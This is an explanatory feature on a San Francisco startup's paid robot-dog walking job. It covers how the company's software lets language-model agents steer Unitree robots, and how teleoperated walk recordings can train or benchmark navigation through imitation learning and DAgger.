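# The San Francisco startup that offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs

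## The job advertisement and the company behind it

A robot dog is a four-legged walking machine about the size of a dog. Some navigate on their own, and others are steered by remote control. In *Robot Dogs*, Becher lists industrial inspection, search and rescue, and companionship among their uses. According to analysts at SemiAnalysis, the two main manufacturers are Boston Dynamics in the United States and Unitree in China. Unitree's cheaper models cost about as much as a good laptop, so a small company can own dozens and focus on software.

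Dimensional, a startup in San Francisco's Dogpatch neighborhood, is writing software that would let AI agents operate robots of many makes. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal someone has set. Most agents act only on a computer, for example by opening files or sending messages. Dimensional wants them to take physical actions too, such as walking to the end of the block.

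In October 2026 the company advertised for people to walk robot dogs around the city for $20 an hour. Near the end of the month its founder, Stash Pomichter, told Kashmir Hill of The New York Times that the walks had led him to conclude that agents "are still very bad at controlling hardware" and that robots still need people. This kind of work could spread if his conclusion holds for agents generally, but if it applies only to the company's software at the time, the job may disappear with the next version.

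### The notice and the walks

Dimensional posted the notice in Bay Area Jobs, a Facebook group, earlier in October and later deleted it. Two Chinese articles include a screenshot of the post and retell much of the Times report. *时薪20美元遛机器狗，这家美企要给宇树机器人装AI智能体* (2026) is from the technology desk of the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), and *美国初创公司时薪20美元招聘“遛机器狗员”，不捡屎但得扛得动15公斤铁疙瘩* (2026) is from 紫牛新闻, a news service in Nanjing.

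The job paid $20 an hour for outings of four to six hours, so a walker could expect $80 to $120 for each. Dimensional promised paid training and payment at the end of every shift. Applicants needed no experience with robots, but they had to be comfortable safely handling equipment of about 33 pounds, a requirement Maxwell (2026) also reported in *SF Startup Behind ‘Robot-Dog Walkers Wanted’ Ad Gets Visit, Threatening Texts*. Compton (2026), in *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*, described the work as operating the robots on "outdoor testing routes", which suggests that the company chose the streets, though no map of them has surfaced.

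The post drew only a handful of comments, and according to 凤凰网, none of the commenters found it odd. One mother wrote that her son was interested and could start right away, but she later said he never took the job. He is the only prospective walker mentioned in the retellings, and none of them names anyone who did the work.

The robots were out in Dogpatch that month. A resident who had seen someone leading a robot dog down the street gave the Times a video and said San Francisco was a strange city and getting stranger.

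Dimensional may well have had robots on the streets long before it advertised in October. On June 6 an X user, Ruthwik Dasyam, posted that San Francisco was "full of robotic dogs" and that people at Dimensional were mapping all over the city. Mara (2026) reproduced the post in *San Francisco Startup Pays $20 an Hour to Walk Robot Dogs*, an article on the website of a Green Bay radio station. One excited post cannot establish how many robots there were or who was steering them, but it raises the possibility that the company's own staff did the early walking and that the advertisement was an attempt to pass the work to hired walkers. Pomichter reached his conclusion less than four weeks after the advertisement, but he may have had several months of walks to go on if they began by June.

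### What a walker does

This work is called teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot, whether from beside it or from another continent. Dimensional's walkers accompany the robot and steer it with a handheld remote or a phone app. Unitree's robots come ready to work with both, so the company did not need to build special controls. The walker sets the direction and speed, roughly as with a toy car, and a program inside the robot works out where to put its feet.

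Beginners can evidently drive the robots, since Dimensional encouraged guests to try it themselves in an undated invitation to an open house at its office. Driving on a sidewalk is harder than on an office floor, and the paid training presumably covered some of the added skills, such as when to cross, how much room to leave passers-by, and how to handle meeting a real dog. Neither Chinese article describes the training.

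The purpose of the walks is to record the surroundings with the robot's cameras and sensors while the walker steers. When a robot overheats or develops a fault, the walker has to carry it back to Dimensional's office, a duty highlighted in the summary of *Robot dogs were supposed to help humans* (Vargas, 2026). This duty explains the lifting requirement. Thirty-three pounds is manageable for a block or two, but a robot that fails in the third hour of a walk could be far from the office, and the accounts don't mention a cart or anyone who comes to collect it.

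Pomichter calls what the walks produce "ground truth". Engineers use the term for a record that they treat as correct and use to train a program or measure its output. Here, the record is of a robot that a person has steered along a street.

Reporters differ on what Dimensional does with the recordings. Maxwell says researchers use them as a baseline to compare how a robot moves when a person controls it and when an agent does. 紫牛新闻 describes them as a database for later training. The Argentine daily La Nación, which ran the Times article in Spanish as Hill's *Se buscan paseadores de perros robot; no se necesita experiencia previa* (2026), said the aim was to teach the company's AI to control the robots better. One set of recordings could serve both purposes, but a few dozen well-chosen walks might be enough for a comparison, whereas training usually takes far more.

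Some comparison evidently took place, since Pomichter spoke of an "experiment" and based his verdict on it, and 凤凰网 reports that the robots walked less well when controlled by agents than by people. Neither 凤凰网 nor Maxwell gives the number of runs, the length of a route, the number of failures or the task the agents had to do. The meaning of "very bad" depends on that task, because steering around pedestrians using camera images is much harder than choosing the next street corner and leaving the rest to ordinary navigation software.

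### The robot

The robots that Dimensional's walkers took out in October came from Unitree and cost about $2,000 each. Maxwell and the Chinese outlets do not name the model, but it was probably the Go2. Dimensional's software documentation, *The Agentive Operating System for Physical Space* (2024), lists two four-legged robots, both from Unitree: the Go2 (Pro and Air), with stable support, and the B1, with experimental support. A company sending beginners out for half a day at a time would be unlikely to pick the robot with experimental support.

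SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the Go2's components lists optical cameras, foot sensors, batteries and a lidar, which measures distance by timing how long laser light takes to return. The cameras and lidar suit the job because together they record what a street looks like and how far away each wall, curb and pedestrian is. A program can later use this data to rebuild the scene in three dimensions and trace the robot's path through it.

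The robot's weight is less certain than most of the coverage implies. Dimensional asked for people who could handle about 33 pounds of equipment. The robot probably weighs close to that, since walkers had to carry it home if it failed, but the figure was a hiring condition, not a measurement. The website of the Houston station 94.5 The Buzz (2026) called the robot "a 33-pound ROBOT DOG", and Mara also gave its weight as 33 pounds.

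Battery life is the larger puzzle. A legged robot uses power even to stand still, because its motors have to hold the body up, and four to six hours is a long time for a small one to run on a single charge. The walkers may have carried spare batteries or recharged at the office. Or the four to six hours may have been the length of a shift, with the robot on its feet for only part of it. It is unclear from the retellings which is true, so a walker paid for six hours might have brought back six hours of street recordings or much less.

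At $2,000, a robot costs as much as 100 hours of a walker's time, or between 17 and 25 outings. A company that uses one robot regularly will soon have spent more on the walker than on the robot.

### Dimensional

Pomichter, who is 26, co-founded his first company, a health technology startup called Fitgenetix, at 14, according to Maxwell, who cites Business Insider. Dimensional's public record dates back to October 19, 2024, when the company created a repository for its software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company describes the software, dimOS, as an open-source operating system for robots. By April 2026, about 3,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it and nearly 500 had made copies to work on. Dimensional still labeled it a pre-release beta then, six months before the advertisement.

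The company does not build robots. Pomichter told the Times that it had bought more than 100 robot dogs and 50 humanoids from manufacturers in the United States, China and Germany. This is a large fleet for a firm that sells no hardware, but a mix of makes is useful for developing software that is supposed to run on any robot.

He wants ordinary people to direct robots in the physical world the way they now give online errands to an agent such as Meta's Muse. He talks about lifting heavy boxes and moving goods, and told the Times he finds it primitive that people still do such work. He envisions robots working in factories, data centers and construction sites, and on security patrols.

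Pomichter already has one of the robot dogs patrolling Dimensional's warehouse-like office at night. He wrote its instructions in plain language, telling it that it was the best police dog in the world and should track anyone who entered the building after midnight. When the robot detects a person, it texts him, and he checks the camera footage to see whether the visitor is a burglar or an employee working late. This is close to what he hopes to sell, but the office has no traffic or strangers, and the robot relies on him to judge whether someone is an intruder.

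Almost all the information about Dimensional's staff and money comes from the company itself. Its recruiting notice, *Member of Technical Staff*, describes a team from MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, the drone maker DJI and the humanoid robot maker Figure, though the open-house invitation lists Berkeley instead of Cornell. The notice identifies the company's backers only by position: the head of Apple's robotics work, the chief executive of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, a cofounder of Google X, and the chief technology officer of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. The company also says in the notice that its team raised more than $200 million "for previous projects", but that figure doesn't show how much money Dimensional itself has.

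In April 2026 the venture capital firm Susa Ventures carried a notice for robotics engineers, Dimensional's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), on its job board. Venture firms generally use such boards to help companies they have invested in, so Susa is probably a shareholder, though the listing doesn't include the sum or date of an investment. In May, Dimensional's *Member of Operations Staff* (2026) listed experience at a "seed or Series A" startup, meaning one in its first rounds of outside funding, as a bonus, which would fit a company at about the same stage. The person hired would coordinate offices in San Francisco and Shenzhen and help run a residency program. None of these notices includes a headcount. The listing site Startup Jobs' *Dimensional Inc* showed eight open positions.

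The company makes its boldest claim in the open-house invitation, where it describes its software as "already shipping" in hotels, data centers, construction sites and industrial settings but names no customers. This seems at odds with the Times interview, in which Pomichter described several of the same places as goals and conceded that agents handle hardware badly. Both statements could be true if customers use the software with people nearby, or use parts that do not depend on an agent. The company's hiring suggests something like this. In its job advertisement *Forward-Deployed Engineer*, Dimensional sought someone to work directly with customers on "closing the last 10%", that is, making advanced robotics software work reliably outside the laboratory.

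### How the story spread

A dozen outlets in four languages have covered the walks, but nearly everything public about them comes from Hill's article of October 27. Vargas had a version online the same morning. Compton followed on October 28, qualifying the account with "reportedly", and Maxwell on October 30, crediting the Times for the founder's remarks. By November 2 the story had reached CNN Indonesia, whose article *Perusahaan AS Bayar Rp360 Ribu per Jam untuk Ajak Anjing Robot Jalan* (2026) lists both Fox Business and the Times among its keywords.

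Some parts of that work are better supported than others. The screenshot backs up the terms of the job, and a resident's video shows someone walking a robot dog. Hill also saw one of the hostile text messages that a man sent to an employee after visiting the office. Pomichter is the only source for the size of the fleet, the purpose of the recordings and the result of the comparison between people and agents. He has no evident reason to run down his own product, which makes his admission of a gap more credible, but he does have an interest in saying that more recording will close it.

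Some details became more definite as the story was repeated. Mara wrote that the robots can get confused in crowds and "freeze in the middle of crosswalks", which sounds like an eyewitness account. Six days earlier, the Indianapolis radio station WJJK had published a looser version of the same list in *HELP WANTED* (2026), saying the robots "might stop walking in the middle of the street" and might get confused or distracted. WJJK's writer was joking about what could go wrong with a startup's product, and neither article gives a place, date or witness, so the crosswalk detail is best left out of any judgment of how well the robots perform. Overheating is better supported, because both Maxwell and 紫牛新闻 connect it with the walker's duty to carry the robot back.

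Mara also reported that the first round of applications had closed and that the company had hinted at more shifts as its trials expand. The closure is plausible because Dimensional had deleted the post. The hint does not appear in Maxwell or in the Chinese retellings, and Mara, who links to the Times article as the original story, does not say where or when the company made it. Coverage then declined. On November 9, Slabbekoorn (2026), in *The Future Of Human Jobs Is Grim*, took the job as a sign of where human work is heading. By early December, no newsroom appears to have followed up on what happened to the walkers.

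It is therefore unknown how many people Dimensional hired, whether any of them came through the Facebook post, or how many hours they walked. It is also unclear whether the company has released any of the sidewalk recordings. It has published recordings of a Go2 before, which anyone who installs dimOS can replay, and the file name of one refers to an office walk. Those files were online by April, so they cannot include recordings from the October walks.

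## How Dimensional's software lets an AI agent steer a robot dog

When Dimensional's software, dimOS, runs a robot dog, a language model chooses where the robot should go, ordinary navigation code finds the route, and a program from the manufacturer moves the legs. Dimensional chose this design early. In its code repository *dimos-unitree*, whose front page has a screenshot from February 2025, agents already did the planning and could call the robot's actions as functions. Pomichter's verdict on agents therefore concerns several programs working together, and any of them could be at fault when a robot walks badly down a sidewalk.

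Dimensional's code is public, so anyone can check how the parts fit together or watch dimOS build a map from one of the company's recordings. The code is good evidence that a function exists, and a company demonstration is evidence that it has worked at least once. Dimensional's guides don't include a count of successes and failures over many street walks, which would be needed to tell how often the software works there.

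Dimensional warns that its software is unfinished. On an early download page, it called the software an alpha release and told developers to "expect breaking changes", meaning updates that could stop their own programs from working. Dimensional later labeled the software beta, and still did in August 2026. It rates the Go2 as stable, Unitree's G1 humanoid as beta and the drones as alpha, but those ratings come from a list of compatible hardware, so the Go2's rating doesn't measure how well an agent drives the robot.

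### Balance and walking

The lowest layer is the locomotion controller, the program that moves the legs and keeps the robot upright. Dimensional relies on Unitree's controller for this. dimOS tells an unmodified Go2 how fast to travel and turn, and the controller converts those speeds into joint movements. Dimensional advertises agents that can connect to data streams all the way down to the motor drivers, but its published navigation system for the Go2 goes no lower than speed commands.

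The split is easiest to see on the G1. According to RoboUniversity's *What is DimOS?*, a lesson in an online course about the software, the humanoid contains two computers. One is sealed and runs Unitree's balance program, which makes about a thousand adjustments a second. The other runs dimOS and sends commands to the sealed one. A standing robot will stay on its feet while a programmer restarts dimOS.

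A walker with a remote control does much the same job as dimOS, because both give the controller a direction and a speed. The controller can fail in either case, for example if a loose leash catches a leg or the robot slips on a wet ramp. If agents did worse than people with the same robots, as Pomichter reported, the cause is probably in the software layers above the controller.

### Camera and lidar

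Those upper layers consist of modules, small programs that each do one job, such as reading the camera or building a map. Modules exchange messages in continuous streams, and each stream carries one type of data. A blueprint lists the modules for a task and connects them, so a developer can start them all with one command. The same mapping module can work with a humanoid or a robot dog if it receives the right kind of data. Dimensional hopes to support robots from many manufacturers this way.

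*Go2 Non-ROS Navigation*, Dimensional's May 2026 guide to moving the robot dog, describes a process that begins with the lidar. Unitree's software simplifies the lidar measurements into a grid of cubes, each 5 centimeters wide, before dimOS receives them. This resolution is fine enough for a wall or a pedestrian but coarse for a taut leash or bicycle spokes.

The camera images travel in a separate stream. Both streams reach dimOS over a network connection, and the mapping module runs by default on an Nvidia graphics chip, which a basic Go2 doesn't have. On a sidewalk, someone would have to carry a suitable computer or keep the robot connected to one elsewhere. If the connection slowed, the software would be steering with outdated data, and a pedestrian could be a step or two away from where the data placed them.

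### Map, position and route

dimOS combines the lidar readings into a three-dimensional map. Whenever a new reading arrives, the software erases everything the map held above that patch of ground and puts the new data in its place. Dimensional calls this column carving. It solves a common problem with mapping a busy place, in which people who have walked on leave "ghost" obstacles behind them. The drawback is that a bad reading replaces a good one just as easily. If the lidar misses a thin pole, the pole disappears from the map until a later reading picks it up.

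The software then flattens the map into a grid and scores each cell by how hard it is to walk across. Flat ground scores 0. A rise of about 7.5 centimeters from one cell to the next scores 50, and a rise of 15 centimeters or more scores 100, which marks ground as too steep or impassable.

A typical American curb is about six inches (15 centimeters) high, almost exactly the limit for a climbable step. A small measurement error could determine whether the robot treats a curb as a step or a wall, so it might try to climb one curb and stop at the next. The default settings also let the robot pass under anything at least 60 centimeters above the ground, which includes most café tables.

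A larger problem is that the grid's values depend only on the shape of the ground. A traffic lane is as flat as a sidewalk, and a curb ramp joins the two without a step, so the agent, a person or some additional rule would have to keep the robot out of the road.

To use the map, the software also needs the robot's position on it. dimOS takes this from the Go2's own running estimate of how far it has moved and turned. Small errors in the estimate add up, and Dimensional admits that its system has no proper "loop closure", in which a robot recognizes a place it has visited before and corrects its map. After a lap around the block, the starting corner could appear on the map a few meters from where the robot first recorded it. Dimensional says the system worked reliably in spaces of 500 square meters, about the area of two tennis courts. The October job required walking down the street, but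 the company warns users that "you won't go down the street to a super market".

The last part of this layer is the route planner. It uses A*, a standard method for finding the best path across a grid, and repeats the search constantly so that the robot can react to new obstacles. It keeps the robot in open space where possible but will take it through a tight gap if there is no other way. The guide describes no attempt to predict where a pedestrian will be a second later, so in a moving crowd, a gap may close before the robot reaches it. The planner would then look for another gap, and if this happened repeatedly, the robot would keep changing direction and be hard for people to walk around.

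Dimensional also supports navigation through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robotics software. Its own system may also have improved between May and October. None of the accounts of the walks identifies which version the robots used, so the software weakness described in the supermarket warning is only a possible explanation for the result.

### Memory, skills and the language model

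A route planner needs a destination in coordinates, but people tend to name a place. One request in Dimensional's demonstrations, for example, is to go and find the kitchen. Spatial memory helps the agent match a name to a location. It stores what the camera saw, along with where and when, and the agent can search these records later. The records can go out of date, since a delivery van that marked a corner in the morning may be gone by noon. Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position would also make the stored locations slightly wrong.

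The agent acts through skills, ready-made robot actions that it can call by name. In an April 2026 guide for programmers, Dimensional lists grabbing, following an object and jumping as examples. A developer creates a skill by marking a piece of Python code as a skill and adding a description of what it does and which values it needs. dimOS passes the description to the language model word for word.

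If a developer leaves out a skill's description, the module fails to load and its skills disappear. If the agent receives general instructions for a different robot, it may try to call skills that do not exist. Boston Dynamics ran into a related problem with its own robot dog, Spot. Its *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes small scripts that convert the choices of Gemini Robotics, a Google model for robots, into commands for Spot. The engineers limited the model to moving between locations, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and placing objects. Even then, a short instruction like "take a picture" did not produce the behavior they expected, and they had to add context to each description. A skill described as "go to the curb" could fail for the same reason, because it doesn't specify how far from the edge the robot should stop.

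dimOS can also offer its skills through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to find out which tools a program has and to call them. A server supplies the list of skills, and the agent fetches it. Developers can therefore connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, without writing a special link between it and the robot. In April only one of the ready-made blueprints included an MCP server, and it was for the Go2.

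The language model is at the top. The standard agent in the April guide used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about two years earlier, in May 2024. Developers could substitute another model, including one that runs on their own computer. Dimensional has not identified the model behind Pomichter's conclusion. If the company still used GPT-4o in October, its experiment would be weak evidence about newer agents.

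GPT-4o runs on remote servers, so the robot has to wait for each reply. How much the delay matters depends on the skill. In one of the guide's examples, a single call moves the robot forward one meter, at half a meter per second for two seconds. An agent that steered this way would need a new reply for every meter. If each reply took three seconds, the robot would spend more time standing than walking. Having each call cover more distance would make the walk smoother, but the robot would be moving for longer on an old decision, with more time for a child or a cyclist to cross its path.

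### From a typed command to moving legs

If someone types "go to the corner and wait" on a computer running dimOS, the software sends the sentence to the agent. The agent's language model also has general instructions for the robot and the list of skills. The model first has to decide which corner the person means. It might find one in the spatial memory or pick one out in a camera image, but either way it needs a point on the map.

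The April guide includes a simple skill for the next step, go_to, which passes two coordinates to the navigation software as a goal. Ordinary robotics code then handles the movement. The planner finds a path across the cost grid, sends the robot a speed and a rate of turn, and searches again as obstacles appear. Unitree's controller turns each command into steps. When the robot reaches the goal, the planner stops sending it forward, and the agent can carry out "wait" by doing nothing.

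During a one-minute walk like this, the language model might make two or three choices, while a balance program that runs a thousand times a second would make about 60,000 adjustments.

In the example, the go_to skill returns the word "Navigating" as soon as it has passed on the goal, before the robot has moved. An agent that mistook this for a report of arrival could begin the next part of an instruction too early. That would do little harm in an office, but it could cause trouble on a street, where the instruction might be to go to the corner, wait for the light and then cross.

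An agent can therefore name a destination and leave the walking to the navigation code, or it can order each movement itself. The coverage of the experiment doesn't specify which method the company used. If Pomichter's agents ordered each movement, slow replies alone might have made them look bad. If they only named destinations, an error in the robot's estimate of its position or a misread curb might explain the poor results as well as any mistake by the model, and a better language model would not be enough to fix them.

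### The night patrol

The patrol in Dimensional's office is the company's most detailed public example of an agent at work. In *Made a robot dog run security patrols at our SF office*, an article written for the company, Yadav says the patrol began with a one-sentence instruction to explore the office for two minutes, then start a security patrol, and "if you see anyone with a hoodie, follow them." Yadav writes that the patrol has run every night since, starting automatically at 2 a.m., and that nobody needs to be in the building.

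The agent divides the sentence into exploring, patrolling and following, and calls the matching skills from a security module. It has to explore first because the patrol code works only in an area the robot has already mapped.

During the patrol, ordinary code chooses each destination. It keeps a record of where the robot has been, samples several unvisited spots, plans a route to each and picks the route that would cover the most new ground. It leaves out spots too close to a wall or an obstacle. Visits expire from the record after a while, so the robot goes back to places it has already checked. Dimensional has published the path of one 26-minute patrol.

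As the robot walks, a program called YOLO detects people in every camera frame and draws a box around each one. Another program compares each person's overall appearance with the description in the instruction. It ignores faces, and Yadav says it works in low light and when the person is seen from behind. If the person matches, the robot begins to follow. Ten times a second, the software measures how far the box is from the center of the image, turns the robot to re-center it, and adjusts the robot's distance from the person. Meanwhile, the agent sends an alert, such as a text message.

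Yadav argues that the robot is not following a script, since a different sentence would produce different behavior. That is fair with respect to the agent, which decides the order of the steps and whom to look for. But developers wrote the patrol, detection and pursuit code in advance, and the security module has only three states: idle, patrolling and following. Yadav also suggests that the robot could use the same module to stop and photograph a package on a warehouse floor, though that would presumably require at least one more skill.

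As 凤凰网 retells it, the "police dog" instruction that Pomichter described to the Times applied to anyone who entered after midnight, with no mention of a hoodie. The company may have changed the instruction between the two accounts. Maxwell writes that the footage he checks after an alert comes from the security cameras. If these are fixed in the building, he can see what is happening even when the robot has lost the person or is facing the wrong way.

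A patrol that runs every night is better evidence than a single staged demonstration. But Yadav, who calls it "the world's greatest security system", doesn't report how many people the robot has missed, how many false alarms it has sent, or how often someone has had to rescue it.

The office is also an easy place for this kind of work. It has no curbs, the robot moves through the same area each night, and at 2 a.m. a person in front of the camera is probably the only one there. On a busy sidewalk, several people might be wearing hoodies, and any of them could step between the robot and the person it was following. The software would have to pick the right box ten times a second, and the robot might already be following someone else by the time a language model detected a mistake.

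## How a recorded walk can train or test a robot

A recording of a person steering a robot dog down a sidewalk can train a program to steer the same way. It can also be a standard for judging an agent that attempts the same walk. News reports about Dimensional mention both uses, sometimes in the same article. Compton wrote of testing routes and also put "for AI training" in the headline. Maxwell described the recordings as a baseline for comparison and also wrote that the company is using the walks to "teach its robot dogs" to get around the city.

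The evidence for a comparison is stronger than for training, because Pomichter has reported the comparison's result, while nobody has described a program that learned from the October walks. The route planner in Dimensional's May guide follows fixed rules about slopes and steps, so it can't learn from a recording. To train on the walks, the company would have to add a navigation program that learns, which the agent could then call as another skill.

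One set of recordings can be used for both training and testing. For *CityWalker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) steered a Unitree Go1, a predecessor of the Go2, around New York City for 15 hours, then used 6 hours of the recordings for training and 9 for testing. Dimensional could divide its walks the same way.

A training recording has to pair what the robot sensed with what the person did at each moment, and it helps to know where the robot was heading. A test depends more on notes about the trial, such as the start and destination, whether the robot arrived, and each time someone had to step in. It also needs the agent to attempt the same route in similar conditions. The accounts of Dimensional's walks mention cameras and sensors but not whether the software saved the remote control's commands. If it didn't, the company could still work out the person's actions from the robot's movements,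 as Liu and colleagues did with lidar.

### From a log to training examples

Imitation learning trains a program to choose the action a human operator chose in a similar situation. It relies on demonstration data, which pairs recordings of what a robot sensed with what its operator made it do. For example, if the camera shows a stroller ahead and the walker pushes the stick left, that image and that command make one pair.

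The closest public match to Dimensional's job is an academic dataset, *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022). Four people used a joystick to steer a Boston Dynamics Spot and a wheeled robot while walking about two meters behind. The robots recorded camera images, lidar readings, and the joystick's commands for speed and turning. The researchers also labeled 12 kinds of social interaction, which makes it easier to find moments when the robot had to deal with people.

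A raw log needs a lot of processing before a program can learn from it. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, started with recordings from FrodoBots, a company that lets people steer small sidewalk robots over the internet as a game. They reduced the sensor data to four readings a second and paired each reading with the player's commands over the next second. Because the logs didn't show where a player was trying to go, the researchers treated a point the robot reached later, up to 150 meters further along, as the goal. Dimensional could avoid guessing at goals by giving its walkers set destinations.

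In mathematical terms, each pair consists of an observation *o* and an action *a*. The program π has a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, and turns an observation into an action. With N recorded pairs, training looks for the θ that gives the lowest average penalty:

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σ L(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

L is the penalty for differing from the operator. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the operator's action. In a simple choice among a few actions, if the program gave the operator's action a probability of 50%, the penalty would be about 0.7. At 5%, it would be about 3.

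A program can score well on average and still behave badly, because most of a walk is straight. Suomela and colleagues found that with an ordinary penalty for errors, their programs learned to drive straight ahead unless they were about to hit something, so the researchers had to give sharp turns up to ten times as much weight. He and colleagues, who had about 50 hours of recordings from the delivery company Coco Robotics, threw out some of the straight stretches and smoothed the recorded paths to remove differences between operators' habits. An hour on an empty, straight sidewalk would therefore be worth much less to Dimensional than an hour of corners and crowds, although the walker would cost the same.

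### Why small errors grow

The training penalty covers only situations that the operator encountered. Once the program is steering, its own actions determine the camera's next view. If the robot drifts slightly toward the curb, the camera shows a view that few walkers would have recorded, because they would have corrected the robot sooner. The program is more likely to make a mistake from this unfamiliar position, and that mistake may take the robot further off course, a problem researchers call compounding error.

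Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how badly a program's mistakes can compound. If a program has an error rate of *e* per step in situations like those in its training data, its total error over a walk of T steps can grow as e × T² in the worst case, because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows. If the operator has also shown the program how to correct its own mistakes, and each one takes limited effort to fix, the total error grows roughly as e × T.

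For example, suppose a robot makes 5 decisions a second for 10 minutes, so that T is 3,000, and *e* is 1 in 10,000. With corrections, e × T is 0.3, or about three mistakes in every ten walks, each soon repaired. Without corrections, e × T² is 900, or nearly a third of the decisions in the walk.

The figure of 900 is an upper limit. If the robot never recovered from a mistake, it would make about 400 bad decisions per walk, averaged across all walks. About 26% of the walks would contain at least one mistake, and the robot would spend a little over five minutes of each of those off course. Doubling the walk to 20 minutes would double the figure with corrections to 0.6 but quadruple the upper limit to 3,600.

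Recordings of smooth human walks do little to fix this. A competent walker keeps the robot near the middle of the sidewalk, so the recordings contain few examples of it heading for the gutter and turning back. Dimensional's paid training may even have made these examples rarer by making the walkers better drivers.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They tried it on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) lays out the steps:

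1. The expert and the learning program share control, so the program gets into situations of its own making.
2. The expert supplies the right action for each situation, including those that resulted from a mistake.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the program trains on the whole collection before the next round.

Letting a half-trained program steer is harmless in a video game but risky on a street. *HG-DAgger* (2018) describes a version for real vehicles, in which the program drives until a human expert sees a problem. In its driving task, a car had to weave past stationary cars. The expert took over by turning the steering wheel, gave the program examples of how to recover, and then pressed a button to hand back control. The method suits only tasks in which a person can spot danger and react quickly.

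A robot dog seems well suited to learning from human takeovers, because it moves at walking pace with someone a few steps behind. The walker would let the agent steer and take over when the robot headed for the curb. A shift would still cost $20 an hour, and it would produce corrections for training and a count of interventions for testing. Accounts of Dimensional's job describe people steering, but someone presumably also accompanied the robots when agents were in control. If the software recorded any takeovers, they may be the most valuable part of the data.

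Researchers can also create examples of recoveries artificially. He and colleagues used recorded video to build a three-dimensional model of each scene, then shifted the robot's path to one side. Software generated what the camera would have seen from there, and the researchers paired these images with a route back to the original path. This let the program practice recovering from mistakes no operator had made.

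They tested the new program on a wheeled robot in four places, by day and by night, with a pedestrian crossing the robot's path twice on each route. The robot reached 90% of its goals and avoided 76% of the pedestrians. With a version of Liu and colleagues' program retrained on the same Coco recordings, it reached 70% of its goals and avoided 29% of the pedestrians. On the longest route, 400 meters, people had to intervene 4 times with the new program and 11 times with the retrained one. Some of the improvement came from a different program design, but in a separate comparison on altered recordings, adding the manufactured recoveries reduced the error in the robot's predicted position one second ahead from 0.91 to 0.65 meters.

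### How to measure a walk

If Dimensional used its recordings as a baseline, it had to decide what counts as walking badly. An obvious measure is path deviation, the average distance between the path the program takes or predicts and the path the person took. Engineers can calculate it from recordings without sending a robot outside.

Measuring how far a predicted path is from the person's path can be misleading. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the closer of two predicted paths points away from the destination. They preferred to measure the angle between the predicted and human directions. They also scored turns, crossings, detours and encounters with people separately, because the 55% of their data with none of these would have dominated an average.

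The Coco tests show that path deviation can be a poor measure of how well a robot will perform on the street. On ordinary recordings, the new program's preferred path one second ahead was 0.34 meters from the operator's, and the retrained program's was 0.35 meters away. But one program needed nearly three times as many interventions as the other on the street.

A person's route is also only one of several good ones. An agent might pass a parked scooter on the right where the walker passed it on the left, and reach the corner just as safely. Later in the day, a delivery van might block the walker's path.

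This complicates training too, because a program that learns the average of "go left" and "go right" may drive into the scooter. He's team avoided this by having the program predict several possible paths, each with its own probability. But Suomela and colleagues got their best results from a simple program that predicts only one set of actions. They suspect that more flexible programs also learned the noise in the players' steering and the robots' cheap sensors.

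Success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot reaches its goal, allows for different routes, but studies count success differently, so the same score could mean different things. Liu and colleagues required the robot to stop within 5 meters of the target and counted every human interruption as a failure. Suomela and colleagues allowed 10 meters because of errors in satellite positioning, and they ignored interventions caused by harassment or made as a precaution when yielding to vehicles.

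A success rate also counts a long detour the same as a direct walk, so researchers can weight each success by path length. In the Coco tests, retraining Liu and colleagues' program raised its success rate from 55% to 70%, but its weighted score fell from 0.46 to 0.44, so it was reaching more goals but by less direct routes.

Interventions per kilometer is the number of times a person had to take over from, stop or rescue the robot, divided by the distance walked. It is probably the best measure for Pomichter's claim that robots still need people, because it counts the help directly. A nervous walker will take over earlier than a relaxed one, so the result also depends on the person.

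A convincing comparison can be inexpensive. Suppose a person completes 95% of a set of 400-meter routes and an agent completes 75%. About 50 attempts by each would usually be enough to show the difference. At one meter a second, the person's attempts would take less than six hours, the length of one long shift in Dimensional's advertisement. The agent's attempts might take longer because the robot could need rescuing. If the company wanted only a baseline, it had little reason to keep hiring walkers for months.

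### What an hour of recording costs

A five-hour walk sampled five times a second produces 90,000 pairs for $100 in wages, or about a tenth of a cent each. A thousand hours would produce 18 million pairs for $20,000 in wages. The company would also have to pay for robots, repairs, payroll costs and someone to organize the work.

Those counts overstate the variety in the data, because neighboring samples are nearly identical. In *EgoTraj* (2026), a dataset of people walking in cities, the mean walking speed is 1.25 meters a second. At that speed, a robot moves 25 centimeters between samples. In 7% of the dataset's frames, the walker was almost standing still.

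Not every paid hour will be usable either. Suomela and colleagues began with about 8,000 hours and kept 4,565 after removing stretches when the robot was stationary or a sensor reading was missing. If Dimensional lost the same share, 1,000 usable hours would cost about $35,000 in wages. Paid walkers with better robots should lose a smaller share, but time spent charging, waiting at lights or carrying home an overheated machine would still reduce the usable hours.

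Several public datasets were available by October. *A Study on Learning Social Robot Navigation with Multimodal Perception* (2023) lists SCAND at 8.7 hours and 40 kilometers. *EgoWalk* (2025) contains 50 hours of people walking around Moscow from summer into winter, with color images, depth images and estimates of their movement. FrodoBots-2K contains about 2,000 hours of robots steered over the internet in more than ten cities.

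| Recordings | Hours | How people made them | Wages for the same hours at $20 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| SCAND | 8.7 | Walked behind two kinds of robot with a joystick | $174 |
| Liu and colleagues, New York | 15 | Steered a Unitree robot dog | $300 |
| *EgoWalk* | 50 | Walked through Moscow with cameras | $1,000 |
| He and colleagues, Coco | About 50 | Steered delivery robots in several US cities | About $1,000 |
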